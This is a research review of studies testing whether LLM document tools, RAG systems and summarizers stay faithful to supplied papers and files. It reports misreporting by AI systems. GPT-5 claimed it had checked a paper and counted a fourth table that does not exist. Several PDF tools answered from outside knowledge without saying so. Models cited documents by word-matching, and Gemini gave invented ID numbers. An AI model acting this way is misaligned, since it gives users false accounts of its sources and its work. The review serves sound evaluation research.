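Invented documents, like those in Roig's RIKER test, stop a model from answering from memory. But a low score on such a test is hard to interpret, because the questions may simply be difficult. Gu and colleagues solve this by building two versions of the same collection, each with more than 6,000 documents. One has real names and the other invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The facts have the same structure in both, and so do the 1,200 questions, each of which requires two to four facts from different documents. The value of the model's own knowledge is then the difference between the two scores:

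knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without any documents, the models had F1 scores of about 20 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones, which confirms that memory didn't help with the invented ones. When the researchers gave the models ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the advantage of real names disappeared, and some models did slightly better with invented names. The models therefore read about equally well in both worlds.

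The advantage of real names returned when the system had to search for the documents. With a single search, it was 4.0 points larger for GPT-5 mini than with no documents, because the search found the right documents more often when the names were real. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced the advantage but did not remove it. A tool that uses retrieval may therefore do worse on a user's private files than in a test on famous subjects, even if the model reads both kinds of document equally well.

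Nguyen and colleagues use invented names to check single answers. Their software replaces the people, places, organisations and dates in a question and its passages, puts the question to the model again, and changes any invented name in the answer back to the original. If the answer depends on the passage, it should change along with the names. In one case, a passage about the footballer Gareth Bale states that he spent much of his career as a winger, and the question is what position he played in his final season. The model originally answered "winger". With three different invented names in place of Bale's, it answered "winger" once and twice replied that there was no information. The software accepts an answer only if at least two of the three versions agree with it, so it rejected "winger".

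Replacing names with invented ones worked better than replacing them with other real names. With invented names, GPT-5.1's answers matched across versions 80.4% of the time when the passage supported an answer and 21.5% when it did not. With real names, the figures were 68.7% and 47.5%, a much smaller gap, probably because the model has associations with real names from training. The method is less useful when the answer is a number and there may be no names to replace, as in a question about how much longer the treatment group slept.

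### Supplying a blank page

The other controls mostly test models, but a blank page can serve as a control for a finished tool that won't answer until the user uploads a source. Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, used this control with NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. In December 2024, they gave it 121 multiple-choice dermatology questions from a bank for the US medical licensing exam. In one condition, its sources were 16 study guides by medical students, 884 pages in all. In the other, its only source was a blank page. They ran each question three times and counted the majority answer.

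NotebookLM answered 90 questions correctly with the notes (74.4%) and 81 with a blank page instead (66.9%). Random guessing can't explain the second score, so the tool must have drawn on what the underlying model learned in training. The notes added only nine correct answers, a difference that was not statistically significant, so an evaluator who saw only the 74.4% might give the notes too much credit. ChatGPT-4o mini answered 102 correctly without any notes.

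A blank page can't support any answer, so a tool that stayed within its source would have declined every question. NotebookLM gave a definite answer in 325 of 363 attempts, or 90%. This is partly due to the procedure, because the researchers asked each question up to three times before recording no answer, and they pasted in the exam questions without telling the tool to use only the source.

The notes did affect the answers. The three runs agreed with each other much more closely when the tool had the notes than when it didn't (0.927 against 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement). On fairly easy questions, the notes raised accuracy from 71% to 89%. On 26 harder questions, the tool got 15 right with the notes and 18 with the blank page, although a gap that small could be due to chance. Lin and Cho suggest that the tool may have retrieved the wrong sections for harder questions.

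The blank page is also an imperfect measure of what the model knows. Lin and Cho point out that it may have kept the tool from answering questions it would otherwise have got right. When they left out the 22 questions the tool had failed to answer at least once, its accuracy with the blank page rose to 77.8%. Comparing this figure with the 74.4% isn't fair either, because the omitted questions were probably harder for the tool. Changing facts in the students' notes would give clearer evidence, because each answer would then show whether the model had relied on the notes or its training.

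### A citation can support an answer without having produced it

The citation measures described earlier check whether a cited passage supports a statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *citation correctness*. Its stricter condition, *citation faithfulness*, also requires that the passage helped cause the model to write the statement.

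Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the model has a document that names Berlin. The model might read the answer in the document and cite it, or it might recall "Berlin" from training and then look for a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call the second process *post-rationalization*. Both processes produce the same answer and citation, so checking the output can't show which one the model used. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for citations afterwards.

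Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the question again. A bare phrase is no reason to cite a document, so they treated citations of the altered documents as a sign of post-rationalization. When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

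This is good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in one document and then cited another that contained the same words. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" may also look like real support at the end of a passage about penguins. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the model's ordinary citations were added after the fact. The study also covered only one model, which is now old.

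Someone checking a single claim needs only a correct citation, whether the model answered from the document or from memory. The difference matters when users rely on the tool without checking its answers. A tool that answers from memory and then finds a matching passage will look reliable on documents that agree with its training, but may fail on one that doesn't, such as a contract with an unusual clause.

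### Should a model repeat a false document?

Tests with changed facts reward models for repeating false statements. One could object that GPT-4o was right to reject the claim that wood is magnetic, and that a model that accepts any document will also repeat dangerous advice. Sun and colleagues give the example of a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache and sandpaper for decayed teeth.

The right response depends on what the user asked for. Someone who wants to know how to treat a toothache needs the truth, and a model that repeats the passage could cause harm. But if the user asks which remedies a leaflet recommends, perhaps to have it withdrawn, the answer should include the motor oil. FaithEval told models to use only the passage, so "wood is magnetic" was the right answer. The result doesn't show how a model should respond to a general question about wood.

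Models can also rely on a passage they were told to ignore. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to disregard the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge but 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. A user who wants the truth therefore can't count on the model to set aside a convincing false document.

The objection also depends on the model's memory being correct where it conflicts with the document. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory. A document may also be newer than the model's training data, or describe a private agreement that the data could not contain. If a company has changed its chief executive since the model was trained, a model that replaces the new name with the old one will introduce an error. When a user has asked about the document, it is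 safer to report what it contains and mention any doubt separately.

A reply can give both versions. Suppose again that the insomnia report's figure of 34 minutes is a typo and the trial found 43. The table shows how four replies should score, depending on the question.

| Reply | Asked what the report gives | Asked what the trial really found |
|---|---|---|
| "34 minutes" | Right | Wrong |
| "43 minutes" | Wrong | Right |
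| "The report gives 34 minutes, but other sources give 43" | Right, with a labelled addition | Right, if it makes clear which figure is correct |
| "34 to 43 minutes" | Wrong | Wrong |

Many scoring rules can't make these distinctions. FaithEval counts a reply as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so "wood is buoyant, not magnetic" could pass because it contains the word "magnetic". A strict faithfulness score would wrongly fail the third reply because the report doesn't support the clause about other sources. A fairer method is to check what the reply says about the report against the report, check what it adds against outside evidence, and record whether the reply distinguished the two.

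Sun and colleagues included tasks in which the right response was to present both answers and explain the conflict. When two passages disagreed, GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 59.7 when both were plausible and 66.6 when one was absurd, so models don't yet do this reliably unprompted.

Judge models can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a supplied correct answer, then compared its grades with human grades on 50 examples. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between people. The toothache question asked only whether home treatment was possible, and the correct answer from the passage was yes. The model being graded answered yes and repeated the passage's remedies, but GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the remedies were dangerous.

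## Tests of document tools on real papers and files

Most benchmarks and controlled experiments put clean text in a model's prompt. When someone uploads a PDF to a commercial tool, the tool also has to extract the text, choose passages, add its own hidden instructions and show where the answer came from. Researchers can test all of this at once by giving a tool real papers or files and checking its answers by hand. These studies are usually small because checking is slow. The results also depend on whether the tester supplies the text or only names the paper, because a tool that has to find a paper itself may never read it.

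### Five PDF tools in Dresden

Between June and August 2025, Dathe and colleagues tested Humata, AskYourPDF, ScienceOS, PDF.ai and ChatPDF, the first tools Google listed for the words "chat", "pdf" and "AI". They paid for the full versions and used GPT-4 in all five. They uploaded one psychology paper about post-traumatic stress disorder in women and, separately, four papers about borderline personality disorder. They wrote the correct answers beforehand, then rated each tool's answers from 1 to 5.

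The answers mostly agreed with the papers. On six questions that tested this, such as how the researchers had recruited their participants, every tool except AskYourPDF scored about 4 overall. AskYourPDF got a 2 and a 3. A 5 required word-for-word agreement, and an answer that kept the meaning in different words got only a 3, so a 4 is a good result and AskYourPDF's 3 doesn't necessarily mean that it made an error.

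The tools differed much more on other measures:

| Measure | Humata | AskYourPDF | ScienceOS | PDF.ai | ChatPDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits missing information (one paper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Admits missing information (four papers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Answers the question asked | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Compares several papers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Highlights the right passage | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

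Dathe and colleagues tested how the tools handle questions that a paper doesn't answer. For the first paper, they asked why women develop PTSD more often than men, and for the other four papers, they asked how the "Chatroom-Task" works. PDF.ai and ChatPDF replied that they couldn't find the answer. The other three tools answered from outside sources without saying so, though their answers may have been true.

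The study tested missing information with only one question for each set of papers. A tool that declines half the time would pass both questions a quarter of the time and fail both a quarter of the time, so the scores can't give a fabrication rate for any of the tools. The study also has no over-refusal rate. PDF.ai did best on missing information but failed to produce a formula that three of the other tools extracted from the four papers, so it may have scored well because it declines more often.

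An answer could also agree with the paper but fail to answer the question, as scientists had noticed when judging answers about their own work. When Dathe and colleagues asked which earlier research supported a finding, most tools stayed on the subject but left out the studies the paper discussed, or named irrelevant ones from the paper.

The tools had more trouble with figures and tables than with prose. Table extraction ranged from missing to highly accurate, and no tool managed to read values from a graph in the four-paper set.

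#### Highlighted passages

All five tools highlight the passages that are supposed to support an answer, but none scored above 3 for this. A 3 meant the highlighting covered more text than necessary or only part of the relevant information. A 1 meant the tool had marked a whole page or section, or the marked text didn't contain the information. Some tools highlighted reference lists, or much the same passage for different questions. ScienceOS sometimes marked a different page from the one it cited. PDF.ai highlighted seemingly random text even when it gave no answer.

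Highlighting is meant to save the reader from searching the whole document. If it is wrong, the reader has to search anyway, and can't tell whether the answer is false or the tool marked the wrong place. Dathe and colleagues suggest that skimming the paper with an ordinary word search might be faster, though they didn't time either method. They recommend using document tools for a quick overview and not for details that have to be right.

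The Dresden scores are rough. Two raters divided the tools between them, so a difference between tools may be a difference between raters. They entered all the questions in a single chat, where earlier answers could affect later ones. GPT-4 was already old when they ran the tests, and the companies may have changed their tools since. The large gap on missing information is the finding least likely to come from a rater's taste, since it is fairly easy to see whether a tool reported that it couldn't find something.

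### Three tools in a newsroom test

Journalists often have to search hundreds of files at once. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so it gave ten answers and the other two tools gave 15 each.

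One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for each of the other tools.

The paper is inconsistent about the sample sizes. According to its methods section, ChatGPT gave ten answers, but its results section reports faulty answers as 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. The other figures suggest that these two results are swapped. Hagar and colleagues classify five hallucinations as alarming, or 14% of the total, and exactly half as moderate, which implies a total of 36. They also report an average of 4 hallucinations per faulty answer for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. If Gemini gave six faulty answers and ChatGPT gave four, the total is 36 (24 from Gemini, 6 from ChatGPT and 6 from NotebookLM). With the numbers as printed, it is 31. The share of faulty answers is 40% for both Gemini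 and ChatGPT either way.

#### How much the difference proves

NotebookLM's two faulty answers out of 15 are weak evidence that it is better. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate of faulty answers runs from about 2% to 40%, compared with about 12% to 74% for 4 out of 10. If those two tools were equally reliable and produced six faulty answers between them, NotebookLM would have two or fewer of the six by chance about 15% of the time. That probability is 11% when the comparison is with 6 out of 15.

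Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every answer as a separate test when the researchers asked the same five questions each time. Gemini and ChatGPT both hallucinated at every collection size when asked to compare a Supreme Court case with a *Washington Post* article about it. That question accounts for five of their ten faulty answers, so replacing it could have narrowed the gap considerably. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't establish precise error rates, but the experiment is also too small to support their conclusion that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt.

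#### Opinions reported as facts

The tools added interpretation, though they rarely invented names or numbers. For example, they described an article as written for a general audience, or a filing as intended for legal practitioners, when nothing in the text indicated this. They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion at a hearing became a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

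When an answer drops an attribution, the error is easy to miss because most of the answer's words are in the source. The "According to P, s" test catches it only if the checker asks whose claim it is. If, according to a news article, a senator thinks TikTok is dangerous, it doesn't follow that, according to the article, TikTok is dangerous. A program that looks for a matching sentence could easily pass an answer that leaves out the senator, and a reader who checks only names, dates and figures would find nothing wrong.

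### Summaries that broaden a study's findings

Scientific summaries have a similar problem when they leave out the limits of a finding. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. The researchers supplied the text each time, through chatbots or directly to the models. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

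- It drops the reference to a particular group. "Among patients having hip or knee surgery, aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin" becomes "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin".
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present. Coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats becomes coffee "does not increase" them.
- It turns a result into advice. A finding that supports a Mediterranean diet becomes a statement that doctors should consider one.

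The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. Only 20 of the original abstracts did. For the second column, the researchers also told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
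| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, as telling people not to think of an elephant tends to make them think of one, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction led to longer summaries, which are more likely to contain a broad sentence, and one such sentence was enough for a summary to count as too broad. Claude was the exception, so the same instruction may not backfire with other models.

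Human experts drew broad conclusions less often than the models. For 100 full articles, the researchers found matching summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The ratio between the percentages would be smaller. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. Careful specialists wrote the human summaries, and writers in a university press office might broaden findings more often.

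Some of the changes are minor. Many readers would accept the change of tense in the coffee example, and researchers often write about results in the present tense. The study measures how often the wording became broader, not how often a reader would be misled. Other changes clearly matter. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, given once a week at two specified doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses and the time limit, and added a claim of safety that the original conclusion did not make.

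Peters and Chin-Yee last tested models in March 2025, so their figures describe models that companies have since replaced. They found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so there is little reason to assume later releases fixed the problem.

### Extracting data for systematic reviews

A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a question. Two people usually copy the same details out of each paper and then settle any differences. Their work gives evaluators a ready-made answer key, so researchers have often tested document tools on this task.

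Tools do well on basic facts about a study and worse on its results. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, uploaded 30 papers to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and to Elicit, a research tool that fills in a table from a set of papers. Elicit correctly identified the design of all 30 studies, and ChatGPT identified 29. Elicit found all the data for the outcome that each review was about in only 22 studies, and ChatGPT did so in 21.

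The gap was wider in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* by Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026). They uploaded 36 studies to three chatbots. The studies were for a guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the chatbot, 82% to 92% of the background entries were marked error-free, compared with 28% to 81% of the outcome entries. Part of this gap comes from the marking, because a background entry passed if about 80% of the information was right, while an outcome entry needed every number to be correct.

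#### Results from newer models

Both of those studies used models from 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, February 2026) tested four much newer models on the text of 91 papers about the use of AI with brain scans. The models filled in 22 fields for each paper, and an entry counted as correct only if it exactly matched the experts' entry after some standardising of format. The table gives the percentage of matches and the number of times each model replied "not reported" when the experts had found an answer.

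| Model | All fields | Simple fields | Medium fields | Hard fields | Wrongly "not reported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 89.3 | 63.3 | 15.5 | 92 |
| Sonar Pro | 52.1 | 88.9 | 54.9 | 12.2 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 92.9 | 52.3 | 8.5 | 26 |
| GPT 5.2 | 46.5 | 89.6 | 47.0 | 2.7 | 101 |

Exact matching explains much of why these newer models scored far lower than the older ones. One of the seven hard fields was each paper's main performance figure, and all four models scored zero on it because they wrote the number in a different form, such as a percentage instead of a decimal. They had the right figure for 89% to 98% of the papers when judged by meaning. Counting those answers as correct would add about 13 points to each model's score on the hard fields. The models also matched the experts on the name of the journal only about a third of the time, more likely because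 they abbreviated it differently than because they couldn't find it.

Other fields required a judgement that the paper doesn't state, such as how well the study followed reporting guidelines. A model can disagree with experts about this without misreporting anything in the paper. The scores therefore measure agreement with one set of expert entries, which only partly overlaps with faithfulness to the paper.

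Claude had a low count in the last column and nearly always supplied a value, but 97% of its errors were wrong values rather than omissions. Sulaimanov and colleagues didn't check how many of the wrong values were invented.

#### Scoring rules and headline figures

A very high score can come from easy questions. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System*", criticised a trial that reported perfect extraction. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. It could fill in all seven fields, such as the study's theme, time and place, from the abstract, and none of the fields required a numerical result.

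The choice of unit affects the result here as much as it does in human marking. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review that used Elicit to draft its data tables, reports that Elicit's entries differed from the human entries in 3 of 15 studies. The differences affected 20% of the studies but only about 0.9% of the individual fields.

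Lenient scoring rules can also raise a score. Helms Andersen and colleagues report precision and recall of about 90% for both Elicit and ChatGPT, but they counted an extraction as correct even if it lacked one item. Elicit's extractions were complete in 89% of cases and ChatGPT's in 84%.

In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Meliante, Coco and colleagues (2025) uploaded papers on glaucoma and found that only 60% of ChatPDF's responses and 51% of Elicit's were fully accurate. The article appeared in September 2025 but dates the research to February 2023, so the results are older than the publication date suggests. Elicit did much better in the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, possibly because the models were better, the fields were easier, or both.

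The human answer key also has gaps. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* by Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, Elicit extracted more information than the human reviewer in 29.3% of cases and the same information in 20.7%. In the other half, its entries matched only partly or differed. If the key lacks a correct detail that the tool found, strict marking could count that detail as an error.

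#### Omissions, inventions and repeat runs

Most extraction errors were omissions or wrong entries rather than inventions. In the sepsis study, missing or incorrect data made up 91% of errors. Helms Andersen and colleagues found made-up, mislabelled or otherwise baseless data in 7 of 180 extractions, and 5 of the 7 included a value that was not in the paper.

These low figures don't show whether the tools would report that a paper lacks an answer, because Helms Andersen and colleagues asked only for information that the papers contained.

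The chatbots' answers also varied between sessions. When Oami and colleagues ran the whole sepsis extraction three times, several weeks apart, only 45% to 66% of the outcome entries agreed. The researchers also compared open-access papers with paywalled ones to check whether the chatbots were remembering papers from training. Accuracy was similar for both, which is mild evidence that memory did not account for most of the correct answers.

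Using two different tools may catch more errors than running the same tool twice. In the study by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit and ChatGPT each extracted the same 90 items. Both were completely right on 70 and made the same mistake on one. On the other 19, at least one tool was wrong and their answers differed, so checking only those items would have caught every error except the shared one. The sample is small, and two tools built on the same model would probably share more mistakes.

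### Naming a paper without supplying it

People sometimes paste a link or a title into a chatbot and assume that it will read the paper. In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, Forero and Nieminen (2026) gave four free chatbots the database ID numbers of five medical articles and asked which statistical software each study used. According to their table, only 3 of the 20 answers were right, and two of those were "none" for an article that used no software.

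The wrong answers look like guesses. SPSS, a common statistics program, appeared in half of the 20 answers, although none of the five studies used it. When Forero and Nieminen later used a conventional program to check 1,740 articles, SPSS was the most common statistics program, at 37%. A chatbot that knew the field but hadn't read the article would therefore do best by guessing SPSS. This makes the results poor evidence of how the same chatbots would handle an uploaded file.

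#### PaperAsk

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much supplying a paper's text helps models check claims about it. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o or GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash links to papers with a claim about each, and asked whether the paper supported the claim. With three papers in a request, the apps got at least one verdict wrong, or failed to give one, in 12% to 18% of cases. When the researchers bypassed the apps and sent the same models the full text, the failure rate fell to between 1% and 3%.

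A request failed if any of its three verdicts failed. If failures were independent, the app results would mean that about 4% to 6% of individual verdicts failed, compared with 1% or less when the models had the text. The claims were fairly easy to check. A typical one was that a paper proposed scaling laws for a certain kind of model, which an abstract would often confirm. The 1% to 3% failure rate therefore doesn't show how reliably a model would find a detail on page 30.

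Failure rates rose to between 54% and 72% when a request included ten papers. Longer requests have more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rates for three papers would predict just 35% to 48%. Wu and colleagues found that the apps often retrieved several times as many sources as they had links for, and mixed this extra material up with the papers in question. They also saw signs that the models read abstracts first and often read nothing else.

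In another task, the apps had to give the last sentence of a paper's introduction, the number of figures and tables, and some captions. One wrong item counted as a failure, and the apps failed on 73% to 91% of papers. They often returned text from the abstract instead of the introduction. Some captions came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased the paper. Wu and colleagues also asked for the number of tables in the conference version of "Attention Is All You Need". That version has three tables, but GPT-5 replied that it had checked it and counted four, and gave a caption for the fourth.

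The products also failed in different ways. When Wu and colleagues asked for the reference details of ten papers at once, ChatGPT tended to return an incomplete list. Gemini always returned ten entries, but 35% of its responses contained invented ID numbers that led to other papers. An overall failure rate counts both failures equally, even though a user can see that a list is incomplete but has to look up an ID number to discover that it is false.

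#### Sources that the tool chooses

Tools that search for their own sources also raise the question of whether those sources are good. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025) compared six systems on 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *'AI is, at its heart and best, a tool'*, the researchers first collected 1,726 papers, and the expert graders didn't know which system had written each answer. NotebookLM, which worked from a curated collection, gave more balanced, complete and well-supported answers than chatbots that searched the web.

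A curated collection both supplies the text and removes weak sources, so the study design doesn't show how much each advantage helped. The experts also judged how well the answers described the field, not only how faithful they were to a source.

Citations don't guarantee that an answer is faithful either. In SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers by Wu and colleagues, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even GPT-4o with web search had this problem. One unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole answer, so most individual statements may still have been supported.

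### Separating the tool from the model

Tests of whole tools can reveal failures that a model benchmark can't detect. In Dresden, all five tools used GPT-4, yet two reported that information was missing and three did not. If that difference holds up with more questions, it must come from the tools' instructions, their retrieval or some other part of their design, and no one could have predicted it from GPT-4's leaderboard score. Humata never cited one of the four papers uploaded together and left it out of every comparison, apparently because it couldn't process the file. A benchmark that places the text directly in the prompt would miss both that failure and the faulty highlighting.

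Such tests rarely show which part of the tool caused a result. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower error rate to how it retrieves and cites passages. But ChatGPT also used retrieval in their test, the tools ran on different models, and the gap could be due to chance. NotebookLM's design also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its sources. It answered most exam questions when its only source was a blank page.

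Users and researchers may not know which model they are testing. The diet review reports that Elicit chose a model for each task from several made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the researchers had no control over the choice. If Elicit gives a different answer next month, the cause could be a new model, a change to the software or random variation.

Running the same questions with and without the product narrows down the cause of errors. PaperAsk made this comparison, but supplying the full text outside the app also removed the web search, the app's hidden instructions and possibly some of its settings. Pasting the full text into the same app with search turned off would better test whether the missing text caused the errors.

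In another experiment, Wu and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of the model and the search tool. They repeated the task of extracting sentences, counts and captions outside the apps, using two models and two search tools. GPT-5 got 88% to 92% of the papers right and GPT-4o got 39% to 51%, so the choice of model mattered much more in this setup than the choice of search tool. The best result from the ordinary apps was 27%. The setups outside the apps took three to five times as long to respond as the apps did, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the apps trade accuracy for speed.
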